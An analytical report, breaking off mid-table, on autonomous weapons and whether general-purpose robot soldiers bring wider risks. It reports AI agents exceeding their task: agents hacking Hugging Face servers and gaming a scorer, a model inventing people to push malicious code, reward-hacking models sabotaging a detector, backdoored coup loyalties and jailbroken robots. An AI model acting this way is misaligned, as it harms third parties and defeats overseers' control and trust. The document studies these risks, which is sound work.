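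Testing a weapon takes longer than building it. The US Navy ordered an uncrewed helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, in 2012 to meet an urgent request, and it first flew a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to get rid of it in 2024. With a similar delay, a complex weapon that first works in 2027 would not be cleared until well after 2029. But skipping tests can leave a weapon unready for combat, as when limited early testing left the Switchblade unprepared for Russian jamming in Ukraine.

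Then soldiers have to learn to use the weapon and trust it. Replicator came without new doctrine, so units received drones with little guidance on how to fight with them. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat.

Steckler considers what would happen to these barriers if the US suddenly found itself in a total war with a country as strong as China:

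| Barrier | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|
| Politics | Falls almost at once, and budgets pass quickly |
| Procurement rules | Fall soon after |
| Culture | Resists at first, then gives way as losses mount |
| Testing | Speeds up, but commanders still demand a minimum of safety |
| Technical problems | More money and talent help, though perhaps not with the hardest problems |
| Industry | Output grows, but missing components and high wages remain |
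| Integration and training | Still take months or years |
| Human approval of attacks | Speeds up in places, but mostly remains |

Many of these barriers are gone in Ukraine, which has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". Yet piloted FPV drones still vastly outnumber semi-autonomous ones, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Bureaucracy therefore can't be the main reason autonomous weapons are rare there. The more likely reasons are that people still do the job better and that piloted drones are cheap. However, the training figure is weak evidence of the demand for pilots in 2029. A pilot needs only about three months to become minimally effective, so an army can train pilots this year and still expect to need fewer later.

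### Whether faster AI would bring robots sooner

In all of these precedents, people did most of the engineering. AI agents can now write much of the code, and they could also build simulations, label training images and work out why a robot fell. If AI does most of this work by 2028, a robot could improve much faster than the Fire Scout did.

How much time this saves depends on how much of the work is software. Suppose hardware and physical testing take *H* years and software takes *S* years, one after the other, and AI makes the software work *k* times faster. The project then takes *H* + *S*/*k* years. With a tenfold speed-up, an eight-year project that includes seven years of software work shrinks to 1.7 years and finishes well before 2029. If only four of the eight years are software, the project still takes 4.4 years, and speeding up the software work alone could not bring it below four.

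The optimistic case therefore assumes that robot bodies are already nearly good enough, that simulation can replace most real-world practice, and that the improved software can run on a computer the robot can carry. All three assumptions are doubtful for humanoids. They still fall over and break motors, and if Rodney Brooks is right about touch, their hands lack sensors that software cannot replace. Racing drones are a more hopeful precedent because they learned mostly in simulation, but their simulator was poor at predicting crashes.

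The assumptions are much more plausible for tracked robots and drones, which armies already own in large numbers. Armies can copy better software to thousands of these machines without building new ones, if the machines have suitable cameras and computers. Allen said at the Brookings event that Ukrainians send out software updates in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically takes months or years. Fast progress in AI could give existing vehicles much more autonomy by 2029, even if it does little for humanoids. A humanoid that first worked well in 2028 would still have to go into mass production. Chinese factories might manage that quickly, but Replicator needed nearly two years to deliver hundreds of drones, most of them a munition that was already in production when the program started.

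## The argument that battlefield competence brings wider risks

Even if nobody can mass-produce robotic soldiers by 2029, companies and armies are already working on the abilities such machines would need. One worry is that a machine able to fight like a soldier would be dangerous in ways that have little to do with its mission. The argument has four steps:

1. Fighting on land among civilians, against people who adapt, requires general abilities such as planning, improvising and understanding others.
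2. Those abilities serve many other purposes.
3. The machine's aims, meaning whatever objective its software pursues in practice, may depart from the mission, and so may its commander's.
4. Such machines therefore bring risks beyond their task.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, but its parts have supporters. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that soldiers need general abilities so that a commander can tell them they may defend themselves but must not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means on the spot. Scharre is not confident that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

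*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, argues that the abilities behind AI progress inherently create new kinds of risk. An AI that writes better code might also write code to copy itself, and one that understands people's preferences might learn to manipulate them. These examples concern AI in general, so applying them to a robot with a rifle takes further argument, and each step of that argument is open to a serious objection.

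### Whether fighting on land needs a general machine

An army can combine narrow modules, such as software that follows a mapped road or a marked target, with a person who supplies the other abilities, instead of building them all into the machine. Ukraine's ground robots already hold positions and take prisoners this way, relying on a remote operator's judgement. If that arrangement is good enough, the argument fails at its first step, because nobody needs to build the general machine.

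The best reply is that supervision may become a formality. A person supervising 20 machines that each need a decision every minute has three seconds per decision. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that the meaning of "human-in-the-loop" is already shifting from hands-on remote control to pressing a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why. Competition adds to the time pressure. Scharre recalls that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines whose decisions were bad but faster.

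These pressures give armies reasons to remove people from the decision, but not necessarily to replace them with a general machine. An army in a hurry can let a narrow weapon choose its own targets and accept more mistakes, as Russia appears to do with the V2U. The objection therefore looks strong for the period to 2029. General abilities become necessary only if an army wants a machine to do most of an infantry soldier's work while out of contact with its operators.

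### Whether the abilities carry over to other purposes

Skill learned in one setting often fails in another. The racing drone Swift beat champions on a track it had trained on, but a change in the lighting could have made it lose. A robot trained to search houses for gunmen might likewise fail at any other job.

However, such a robot would be a poor soldier, because houses differ and the enemy changes tactics once the old ones stop working. If land combat requires general abilities, a robot that is good at it must have skills that carry over to new situations.

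The wider risks depend on how far a robot's combat skills transfer to other tasks. Searching a house for gunmen is very similar to searching it for dissidents, and guarding a bridge is similar to guarding a seized television station. Misuse by people requires only this kind of transfer between similar tasks. Breaking into a computer network or persuading a guard to open a gate is much less like infantry work, and combat practice would not obviously teach a robot to do either.

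A robot could still have those more distant skills if its developers used a general-purpose AI model as its planner, as many do. Such a model can write code and persuade people before anyone connects it to a robot. An army could avoid this by training a small model only for military tasks, and a small model would also be easier to fit on the robot. It is unclear whether such a model could handle a house full of strangers.

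### Whether ability implies motive

One objection to this argument is that a robot's ability to steal an ammunition truck does not show that it would, because it has no reason to. People want power, revenge and safety partly because evolution gave them those drives, and engineers don't need to build them into a machine.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell argue that AI could be dangerous without "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". The risk they describe comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this problem in 1960, and they say it remains unsolved.

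Suppose an army trains a robot to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a bridge and rewards it for every hour without a crossing. The robot could earn a perfect score by blowing up the bridge, or by firing at every vehicle that approaches, including ambulances. It could also score better by staying at the bridge after its commander has ordered it to withdraw. Pursuing a learned objective that differs from what the army wanted would be enough to cause any of this, even if the robot had no hatred or ambition.

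Dafoe and Russell's reply is weaker for near-term robots than for the systems they had in mind. A machine less capable than its designers will find fewer surprising shortcuts, and testers are more likely to catch those it does find. But even a machine without great intelligence can cause harm if it has a bad objective, and in some experiments AI agents have already gone beyond their instructions.

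The objection also doesn't rule out a commander with bad motives. Someone planning a massacre would want a robot with no aims of its own.

### Whether robots can act for long without people

A robot that escaped human control would soon need recharging, and later repair. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that robots building other robots and launching them on their own are not a near-term prospect, and that a human is always involved at some level.

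Dependence on supplies mainly limits what machines could do without human help, so it is a good reason not to expect a robot rebellion by 2029. It is a much weaker safeguard against other harms, because many of them take less time than a battery charge lasts. A wrongful shooting takes a second, and armed robots could storm a parliament in an afternoon. A human leading the operation could also supply batteries and ammunition.

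The limit may also weaken as armies automate their supply lines. But a system that could make its own batteries and replacement motors would need mines and factories as well as robots, and no such system is close to being built.

### Four risks with different causes

"Risks beyond the task" covers several problems, and an army could solve one of them while making another worse.

| Risk | Who or what goes wrong | How much it depends on generality |
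|---|---|---|
| Mistaken killing | Software misjudges a person or an object | Little: narrow weapons already do this |
| Capture or repurposing | Someone else gains control of the machine | Moderately: a general machine has more uses |
| Seizure of power by a small group | The people in command | Heavily, if machines must replace soldiers and police |
| Loss of control | The machine's objective, or the way many machines interact | Heavily for a deliberate escape, little for rapid escalation |

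Mistaken killing is the most immediate of these risks. Russell (2022) recalls that Human Rights Watch wrote to him in February 2013, asking him to support a campaign against killer robots. The organization raised the possibility that such weapons would accidentally target children playing with toy guns, and pointed out that robots lack the compassion that can restrain soldiers. Waldman, in *How killer robots will save us all*, objects that people who dwell on such errors ignore the civilians who die because of poor human decisions. He is right that soldiers are the proper comparison. But robots that run the same software share its flaws, so a toy gun that fools one will probably fool the rest, whereas other soldiers would not usually repeat one frightened soldier's mistake.

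Capture is already a concern for narrow weapons, which is why the VGI-9 guidance system has a PIN code. A working robotic soldier would have more uses for a thief than a drone that only recognises tanks, because the thief could give it a new job in plain language. The robot's software might also be worth more than its body. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* suggests that good performance in combat may require specialised training data that insurgents cannot get. A captured robot would contain a model already trained on such data, and the insurgents could copy it. Encryption and automatic erasure would help if the robot still had power when it was captured.

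### When nobody can refuse the order

People who seize power by force need others to carry out their orders, and those others sometimes refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops did not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

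- Political or military leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to them, so they would no longer need human supporters.
- The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots might then pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
- A few insiders could keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and use them to gain power.

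Much of the paper concerns AI that outperforms human experts, so its warning mainly applies to a period beyond the next three years. Replacing soldiers could become a problem earlier, because a robot could help with a coup without expert-level intelligence. It would have to guard doors, search offices and detain people without killing those the plotters need alive. An explosive drone can threaten a minister but can't make an arrest, so these tasks require a robot with more general abilities.

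Robots would still need people to maintain them, but perhaps far fewer than the soldiers they replaced. Suppose a plotter wants 1,000 armed robots on the streets at all hours. If each works for four hours and then charges for two, the plotter needs 1,500. If each needs one hour of a technician's time a day, about 190 technicians working eight-hour shifts could keep them running. Keeping 1,000 soldiers on duty at all hours in eight-hour shifts takes 3,000 soldiers, so with robots the plotter would have to win over about one-sixteenth as many people. The one-hour maintenance figure is invented, and today's humanoids would need much more attention.

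Remotely operated robots offer less of an advantage because every machine that moves or fires has an operator who can refuse, which is a reason to keep operators even where they slow the machines down. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also believe that robots that replace troops threaten representative government unless careful safeguards prevent tyrannical use.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI systems assisting coups, audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. With several suppliers, one hidden loyalty would not give a plotter control of the whole army. Rules that make robots refuse illegal orders are harder to get right. A robot that obeys every order is useful to a plotter, but one that refuses orders it judges illegal is difficult to correct when it misreads the law. An alternative is to require approval from several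 institutions before armed robots can operate inside the country, so that a plotter would again need accomplices.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human seizure of power using AI could lead to loss of control over the AI. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to take power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems had objectives of their own, they could then very easily keep the power for themselves. This is plausible for highly capable AI, but much less so for robots that can only patrol a street and follow simple orders.

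### Losing control through speed

Control can also fail even when every machine does what its designers intended. Scharre compares this to a flash crash in the stock market, in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and prices collapse before anyone can intervene. In a "flash war", two armies' autonomous weapons would react to each other's movements just as quickly, and the fighting would escalate before either government made a decision.

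Scharre points out that nobody can call a timeout in a war. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently, but these work because one exchange has authority over all the traders. Some Chinese scholars use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human control. Scharre thinks it might take several decades to reach that point.

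A flash war would require fast weapons and permissive rules for firing them, but very little general intelligence. Automated air defences are a small-scale precedent. The American Patriot system was involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003, and its speed and permission to fire were enough to make it dangerous without much intelligence.

### The dispute over Slaughterbots

Russell has long argued that small, cheap weapons could cause enormous harm. *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, an earlier article he wrote with Tegmark and Walsh, warned of low-cost micro-robots that could "anonymously kill thousands". In November 2017 he put the idea into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which tiny drones find people and kill them with explosive charges. Terrorists get hold of the drones, and massacres follow around the world. Russell told Crowder (2017) that little of his one-page outline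 survived in the film, and that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, funded the production.

Scharre replied in December. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he said that the film "works great" as propaganda but fails as an argument for banning autonomous weapons. He accepted that the technology existed. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he attributed to the film and his verdict that they range from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Nine years later, they look like this:

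| Assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction | Russia and Ukraine make millions of drones a year, but most are larger and meant for use against armies |
| No effective defence exists | Nets, guns and interceptors stop many drones, but jamming the control link does not stop one that flies without it |
| Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists | Partly true: some armed groups have such weapons, though seldom in the numbers the film shows |
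| Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks | No known group has carried out a mass attack with autonomous drones |

Scharre also wrote that terrorists already had access to the basic technology and that nothing could keep it from them. He therefore disagreed with Russell mainly about scale, meaning whether anyone would build huge numbers of these drones, lose control of them and leave cities undefended.

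Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered in January 2018 that autonomy provides scale. Because the weapons need no individual supervision, a small number of people could launch as many as they could obtain. They added that this danger has nothing to do with machines turning against humanity. Bondar and Mande estimate that a piloted FPV strike in Ukraine takes three to six people. At that rate, 1,000 simultaneous strikes would take 3,000 to 6,000 people, while a dozen might be able to launch 1,000 autonomous drones.

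Events have supported parts of both positions. Mass production of small armed drones proved realistic, and onboard targeting has reached the battlefield. In a discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a sceptic argued three years after the film that nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were not very easy to make or very useful. That argument now looks weak for armed drones in general, but it holds up better for palm-sized drones that hunt civilians. Armies have little use for a weapon that kills at random, and terrorists already have simpler ways to do so.

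An attacker who doesn't care whom a drone hits can skip the hardest part of targeting, deciding whether a person is a valid target. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* notes that insurgents may tolerate error rates that others would find unacceptable. But it doubts that small drones will soon be able to move quickly through a city while planning how to reach their victims. It also warns against assuming that resource-poor groups could produce thousands of these drones a day.

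Danger depends less on generality than the four-step argument implies. A large number of narrow weapons could kill more people than a few general ones, and a ban that covered only humanoid soldiers would leave those narrow weapons unrestricted.

### Whether a machine that understands more kills fewer civilians

General understanding could also make a weapon safer. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system indicated to the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. He also thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar crews saw nothing. He thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false, but he reported a malfunction.

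Scharre uses the Petrov case to argue for keeping humans in charge, because an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. Yet Petrov relied on knowledge that a narrow missile detector lacks, about strategy, unreliable technology and the consequences of a mistake. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, suggested that today's large language models might have such knowledge, since developers can train them to be cautious and they have enough context to find a five-missile attack odd. On the battlefield, a robot with the same kind of knowledge might infer that a man carrying a long metal object towards a broken tractor is probably a mechanic.

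An army could use this understanding without building it into a machine that can do everything else. In the earlier example of a drone searching the countryside, the recogniser produced 9.5 true alarms and 9.9 false ones. Suppose a second, more general model reviews each alarm and can only cancel attacks. If it cancels 90 percent of the false alarms and 5 percent of the true ones, about one false alarm and nine true ones remain. The share of alarms that are false falls from 51 percent to about 10 percent. That is still far too high near a village, and both models might misclassify the same image. The second model would also have to be fast enough to run on the drone. But it could reduce wrongful attacks without being able to plan or start a mission.

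Better recognition prevents mistakes, but it also makes deliberate crimes easier to carry out. A robot might recognise a child and still shoot because its commander told it to clear the street. This was part of the point about compassion in the letter to Russell.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons do not increase civilian casualties compared with conventional war. They still expect harm, because leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers will find it politically easier to start wars. If robots cut civilian deaths per war by 30 percent, a 43 percent rise in the number of similar wars would cancel the benefit. Nobody knows whether robots would have such an effect. Weaker countries might also turn to terrorism, since they could no longer deter an attacker by killing its troops. Journalists would find it harder to see what the machines had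 done.

### One corrupted order, two machines

The difference between narrow and general machines is clearest when something goes wrong before the mission starts. Suppose a commander orders an attack on military trucks beside an ammunition store in a wood, but an error changes the coordinates to those of a warehouse in an inhabited town eight kilometres away. The order goes to both an autonomous drone that recognises trucks and a hypothetical robotic soldier. Neither can communicate with the commander after departure.

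| Stage | Narrow drone | Robotic soldier |
|---|---|---|
| On receiving the order | Rejects it if an automatic check finds the error | Does the same, or notices that a town does not match its briefing |
| On the way | Flies to the coordinates, crashes or runs out of power | Continues, turns back, waits for contact or tries to work out the intended location |
| At the warehouse | Finds no match and lands, or attacks a delivery van | Leaves, questions people, searches the building or shoots a guard who resists |
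| After the first mistake | Nothing, because the strike destroyed it | Stops, looks for more targets, takes a vehicle or passes the bad order to other robots |
| If a correction arrives late | Cannot respond after the strike | Obeys, or dismisses the correction as an enemy trick |

A robotic soldier has more ways than a drone to avoid a disaster or make it worse. The drone's single warhead could kill several people, but it limits the harm one machine can do. The robotic soldier could keep making decisions for hours, and some of them, such as guessing where its commander meant it to go, would look like initiative if they turned out well.

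The average danger of each machine depends on how often it fails to catch a corrupted order and how much harm it then does. If, to use invented figures, the drone's checks catch half of all corrupted orders and the robotic soldier's catch 95 percent, the drone acts on ten times as many. The robotic soldier is then more dangerous only if its uncaught errors do more than ten times as much harm on average. Nobody can measure the real percentage for the robotic soldier, because it does not exist.

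The number of machines that receive the order matters too. If a headquarters sends the same wrong coordinates to 200 drones, up to 200 warheads may hit the town, even though none of the drones can improvise. An electronic signature on each order would catch most transmission errors and forgeries for both the drone and the robotic soldier, but not a commander's own typing mistake. A boundary around the permitted area would help with typing mistakes and prevent almost any error by the drone outside the wood. It would also keep the robotic soldier out of the town, but inside the boundary the robot could still misjudge a forester or a surrendering driver.

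## Experiments and incidents in which AI systems went beyond their task

Nobody can yet test how a robotic soldier would respond to a corrupted order. The best available evidence on whether general abilities lead machines to go beyond their task comes from some laboratory experiments and from incidents with other systems. Narrow weapons have killed the wrong people, and AI agents with much broader abilities have broken into computers they had no permission to access.

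### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that finds incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it.

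The Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and no working link to other units that might have corrected the mistake.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the war and nine ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, which gave the Patriots an extreme version of the false-alarm problem that a drone has over open countryside. Their two fatal errors amount to about one per 20,000 flights, a rate that would look excellent in a trial, though many of those flights never came near a battery.

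The Patriots stayed within their task of identifying and destroying missiles, but they misclassified aircraft as missiles. A more general system might have done better, for instance by detecting that the supposed missile was descending towards a friendly airfield.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

A trained agent can keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and Grey and Segerie class it as misalignment because it happens even when everyone involved has good intentions.

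*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged monsters and jumped over gaps, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so even a perfect score could not show which one the agent had learned. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests. After training on levels where keys were scarce, they kept collecting keys even when they had more than they could use.

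A robot could fail in the same way. If everyone on the far side of a river was an enemy in every training exercise, the robot might learn to shoot at people across rivers, and it would pass all the exercises. More varied training helps, but the developers have to know what to vary. In the coin game, putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

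These were small agents in simple games, so the results show that the failure is possible but not how common it would be in a robot. The failure does not require generality, because it occurred in an agent that could only play one game. Generality mainly affects how much harm an agent can do once it has the wrong goal.

### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. In about 20 percent of its answers to a chosen set of questions, the model gave malicious advice or made other harmful statements, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model never did. On a wider set of questions, the trained model's rate was about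 6 percent.

The effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class, the model behaved almost normally, though the code was the same. In another version of the experiment, the bad behaviour appeared only when a question contained a trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed it.

Other teams have reproduced the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They also found a weaker effect in a very small model, with half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse most of the misalignment. In January 2026, Betley and colleagues published an extended version of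 their study in *Nature*, reporting misaligned answers up to about 50 percent of the time in some models.

Most of these experiments scored a model's answers, and a model that writes something sinister in a chat may not act on it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing actions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks and then asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating. It sabotaged the tool in 12 percent of attempts. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly behaved well elsewhere.

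No public study seems to have tested whether training a model for military tasks has a similar effect. The security-class result gives some reason for optimism, since developers could present force in the training examples as lawful and limited by rules. A model trained on the records of a unit that shot prisoners would be far more worrying, even if its owners planned to use it only for driving.

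Tests of general-purpose models controlling robots are few and small. In one part of Butter-Bench, Andon Labs told models that their robot's battery was failing and offered a charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential laptop screen. One model sent a picture too blurry to read, and it may not have understood that the screen was confidential. Another refused but revealed where the laptop was. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues got three robot systems directed by language models, including a robot dog, to carry out harmful instructions that their safeguards should have blocked. Because people caused this misbehaviour, it is evidence about capture and misuse rather than about robots leaving their task unprompted.

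### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. Each agent was meant to work alone, without access to the open internet.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate on its premises for six days. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the company's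 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents recognised that this was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, one agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

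Faulty tasks were a large part of the cause. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

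The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They did not submit these answers because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

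OpenAI and the outside investigators give somewhat different accounts of the motive. In its first statement in July, OpenAI said that the models had looked for secret information they could use to cheat, and its later report says that they were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

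| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and many agents had both of the disputed motives. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and there is no sign that they were hostile to Hugging Face. The third row matters for the wider argument about general machines because two-thirds of these agents were interested in gaining access that would be useful for many purposes, a limited form of seeking power as a means to an end.

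OpenAI's test conditions made the attack more likely. The company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and let some agents work for days. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In its own test after the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could, in the best case, reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

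The agents' training had also taught them to behave this way. In one training task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the website had no function for this. The agent took more control of the computer than it had been given, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour increased over part of the model's training. An army that rewarded a robot only for completing missions could likewise teach it to exceed the control it had been given.

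Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 long transcripts. The same model powered about 5 percent of the attackers, and the investigators warn that it may have interpreted the transcripts too charitably. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the report notes any redaction that the investigators thought important. The main numbers are probably sound because the investigators traced messages to the individual agents that sent them, but the account of why those agents acted as they did is less certain.

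### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in Britain

Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. It had given agents the job of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
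|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so they were not independent events. The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because even 44 runs of one model without an incident would be compatible with a true incident rate of almost 7 percent.

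The conditions were permissive, as they were at OpenAI. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible. But some agents broke the limits even in runs where they had all the information they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

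The dispute in this case is about whether Mythos 5 believed its victims were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the model's notes to state that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. The model's reasoning errors always led it to conclude that the target was simulated. An honestly confused model should sometimes make the opposite mistake, so this pattern looks like rationalisation.

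Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates the same behaviour. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted its models from one point in the original record, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Each replay began when the agent was already well on the way to attacking, so the 83 percent does not measure how likely the model is to attack in an ordinary task. But the comparison suggests that models with similar general abilities can differ greatly in whether they stay within their task.

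XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether some newer models behave better because of better training or because they are more aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the improvement might disappear in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues also found results like those for Mythos 5 in other companies' models.

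### How far this applies to armed robots

None of these agents carried a weapon, and no public experiment appears to have tested whether an armed general-purpose robot would go beyond its task. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always hold for another. That is a good reason to compare the conditions in detail before drawing conclusions about weapons from the July incidents.

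A robot is less worrying than an agent on the internet in several ways. The agent can reach computers on any continent in seconds, while a robot can reach only the places it can walk or drive to before its battery runs out. A robot whose link is jammed can't break into a distant network or recruit hundreds of other agents. Its owners can also build in limits that its software cannot alter, such as a separate circuit that disables the gun outside a set area. And a narrow weapon cannot do what Mythos 5 did, because a module that follows a marked tank cannot invent a false identity.

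Other differences make a robot more worrying. Hugging Face could revoke stolen passwords, and the maintainer in the British case had time to read the suspicious code and reject it. Nobody could intervene in these ways after a robot had fired a gun. Detection may also be too slow. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of declaring an incident, which is fast for a computer laboratory but would be far too late if a robot were attacking a village.

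Two of the test conditions resemble conditions in war. An army can't keep every safeguard that a company puts on a public chatbot, because a weapon that refuses to attack anything is useless. Missions also often become impossible, such as when a bridge collapses or the enemy moves. A general-purpose robot that responded to an impossible mission by looking for forbidden ways to complete it would often have the opportunity.

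The Hugging Face case also suggests a danger for groups of robots. Agents took assignments from other agents that had no authority over them, and some gave up their own chance of success because others urged them to. This may be because OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in certain settings. An army would also want its robots to cooperate, so it would have to make sure they could tell a commander's order from another robot's suggestion.

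The July incidents are therefore good evidence that capable agents sometimes knowingly exceed their instructions to complete a task, but weak evidence about how often an armed robot would do so. They also provide little evidence about whether training for combat makes the problem worse, because nobody had trained these agents to fight.

### What a fair test would compare

A direct test would put narrow and general controllers in the same robot body and send them on the same missions. The robot would carry a laser of the kind soldiers use in exercises in place of a gun, and actors would play civilians and enemies. Four controllers would separate the main explanations:

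| Controller | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Narrow modules for driving, recognition and firing | How many violations occur without general abilities |
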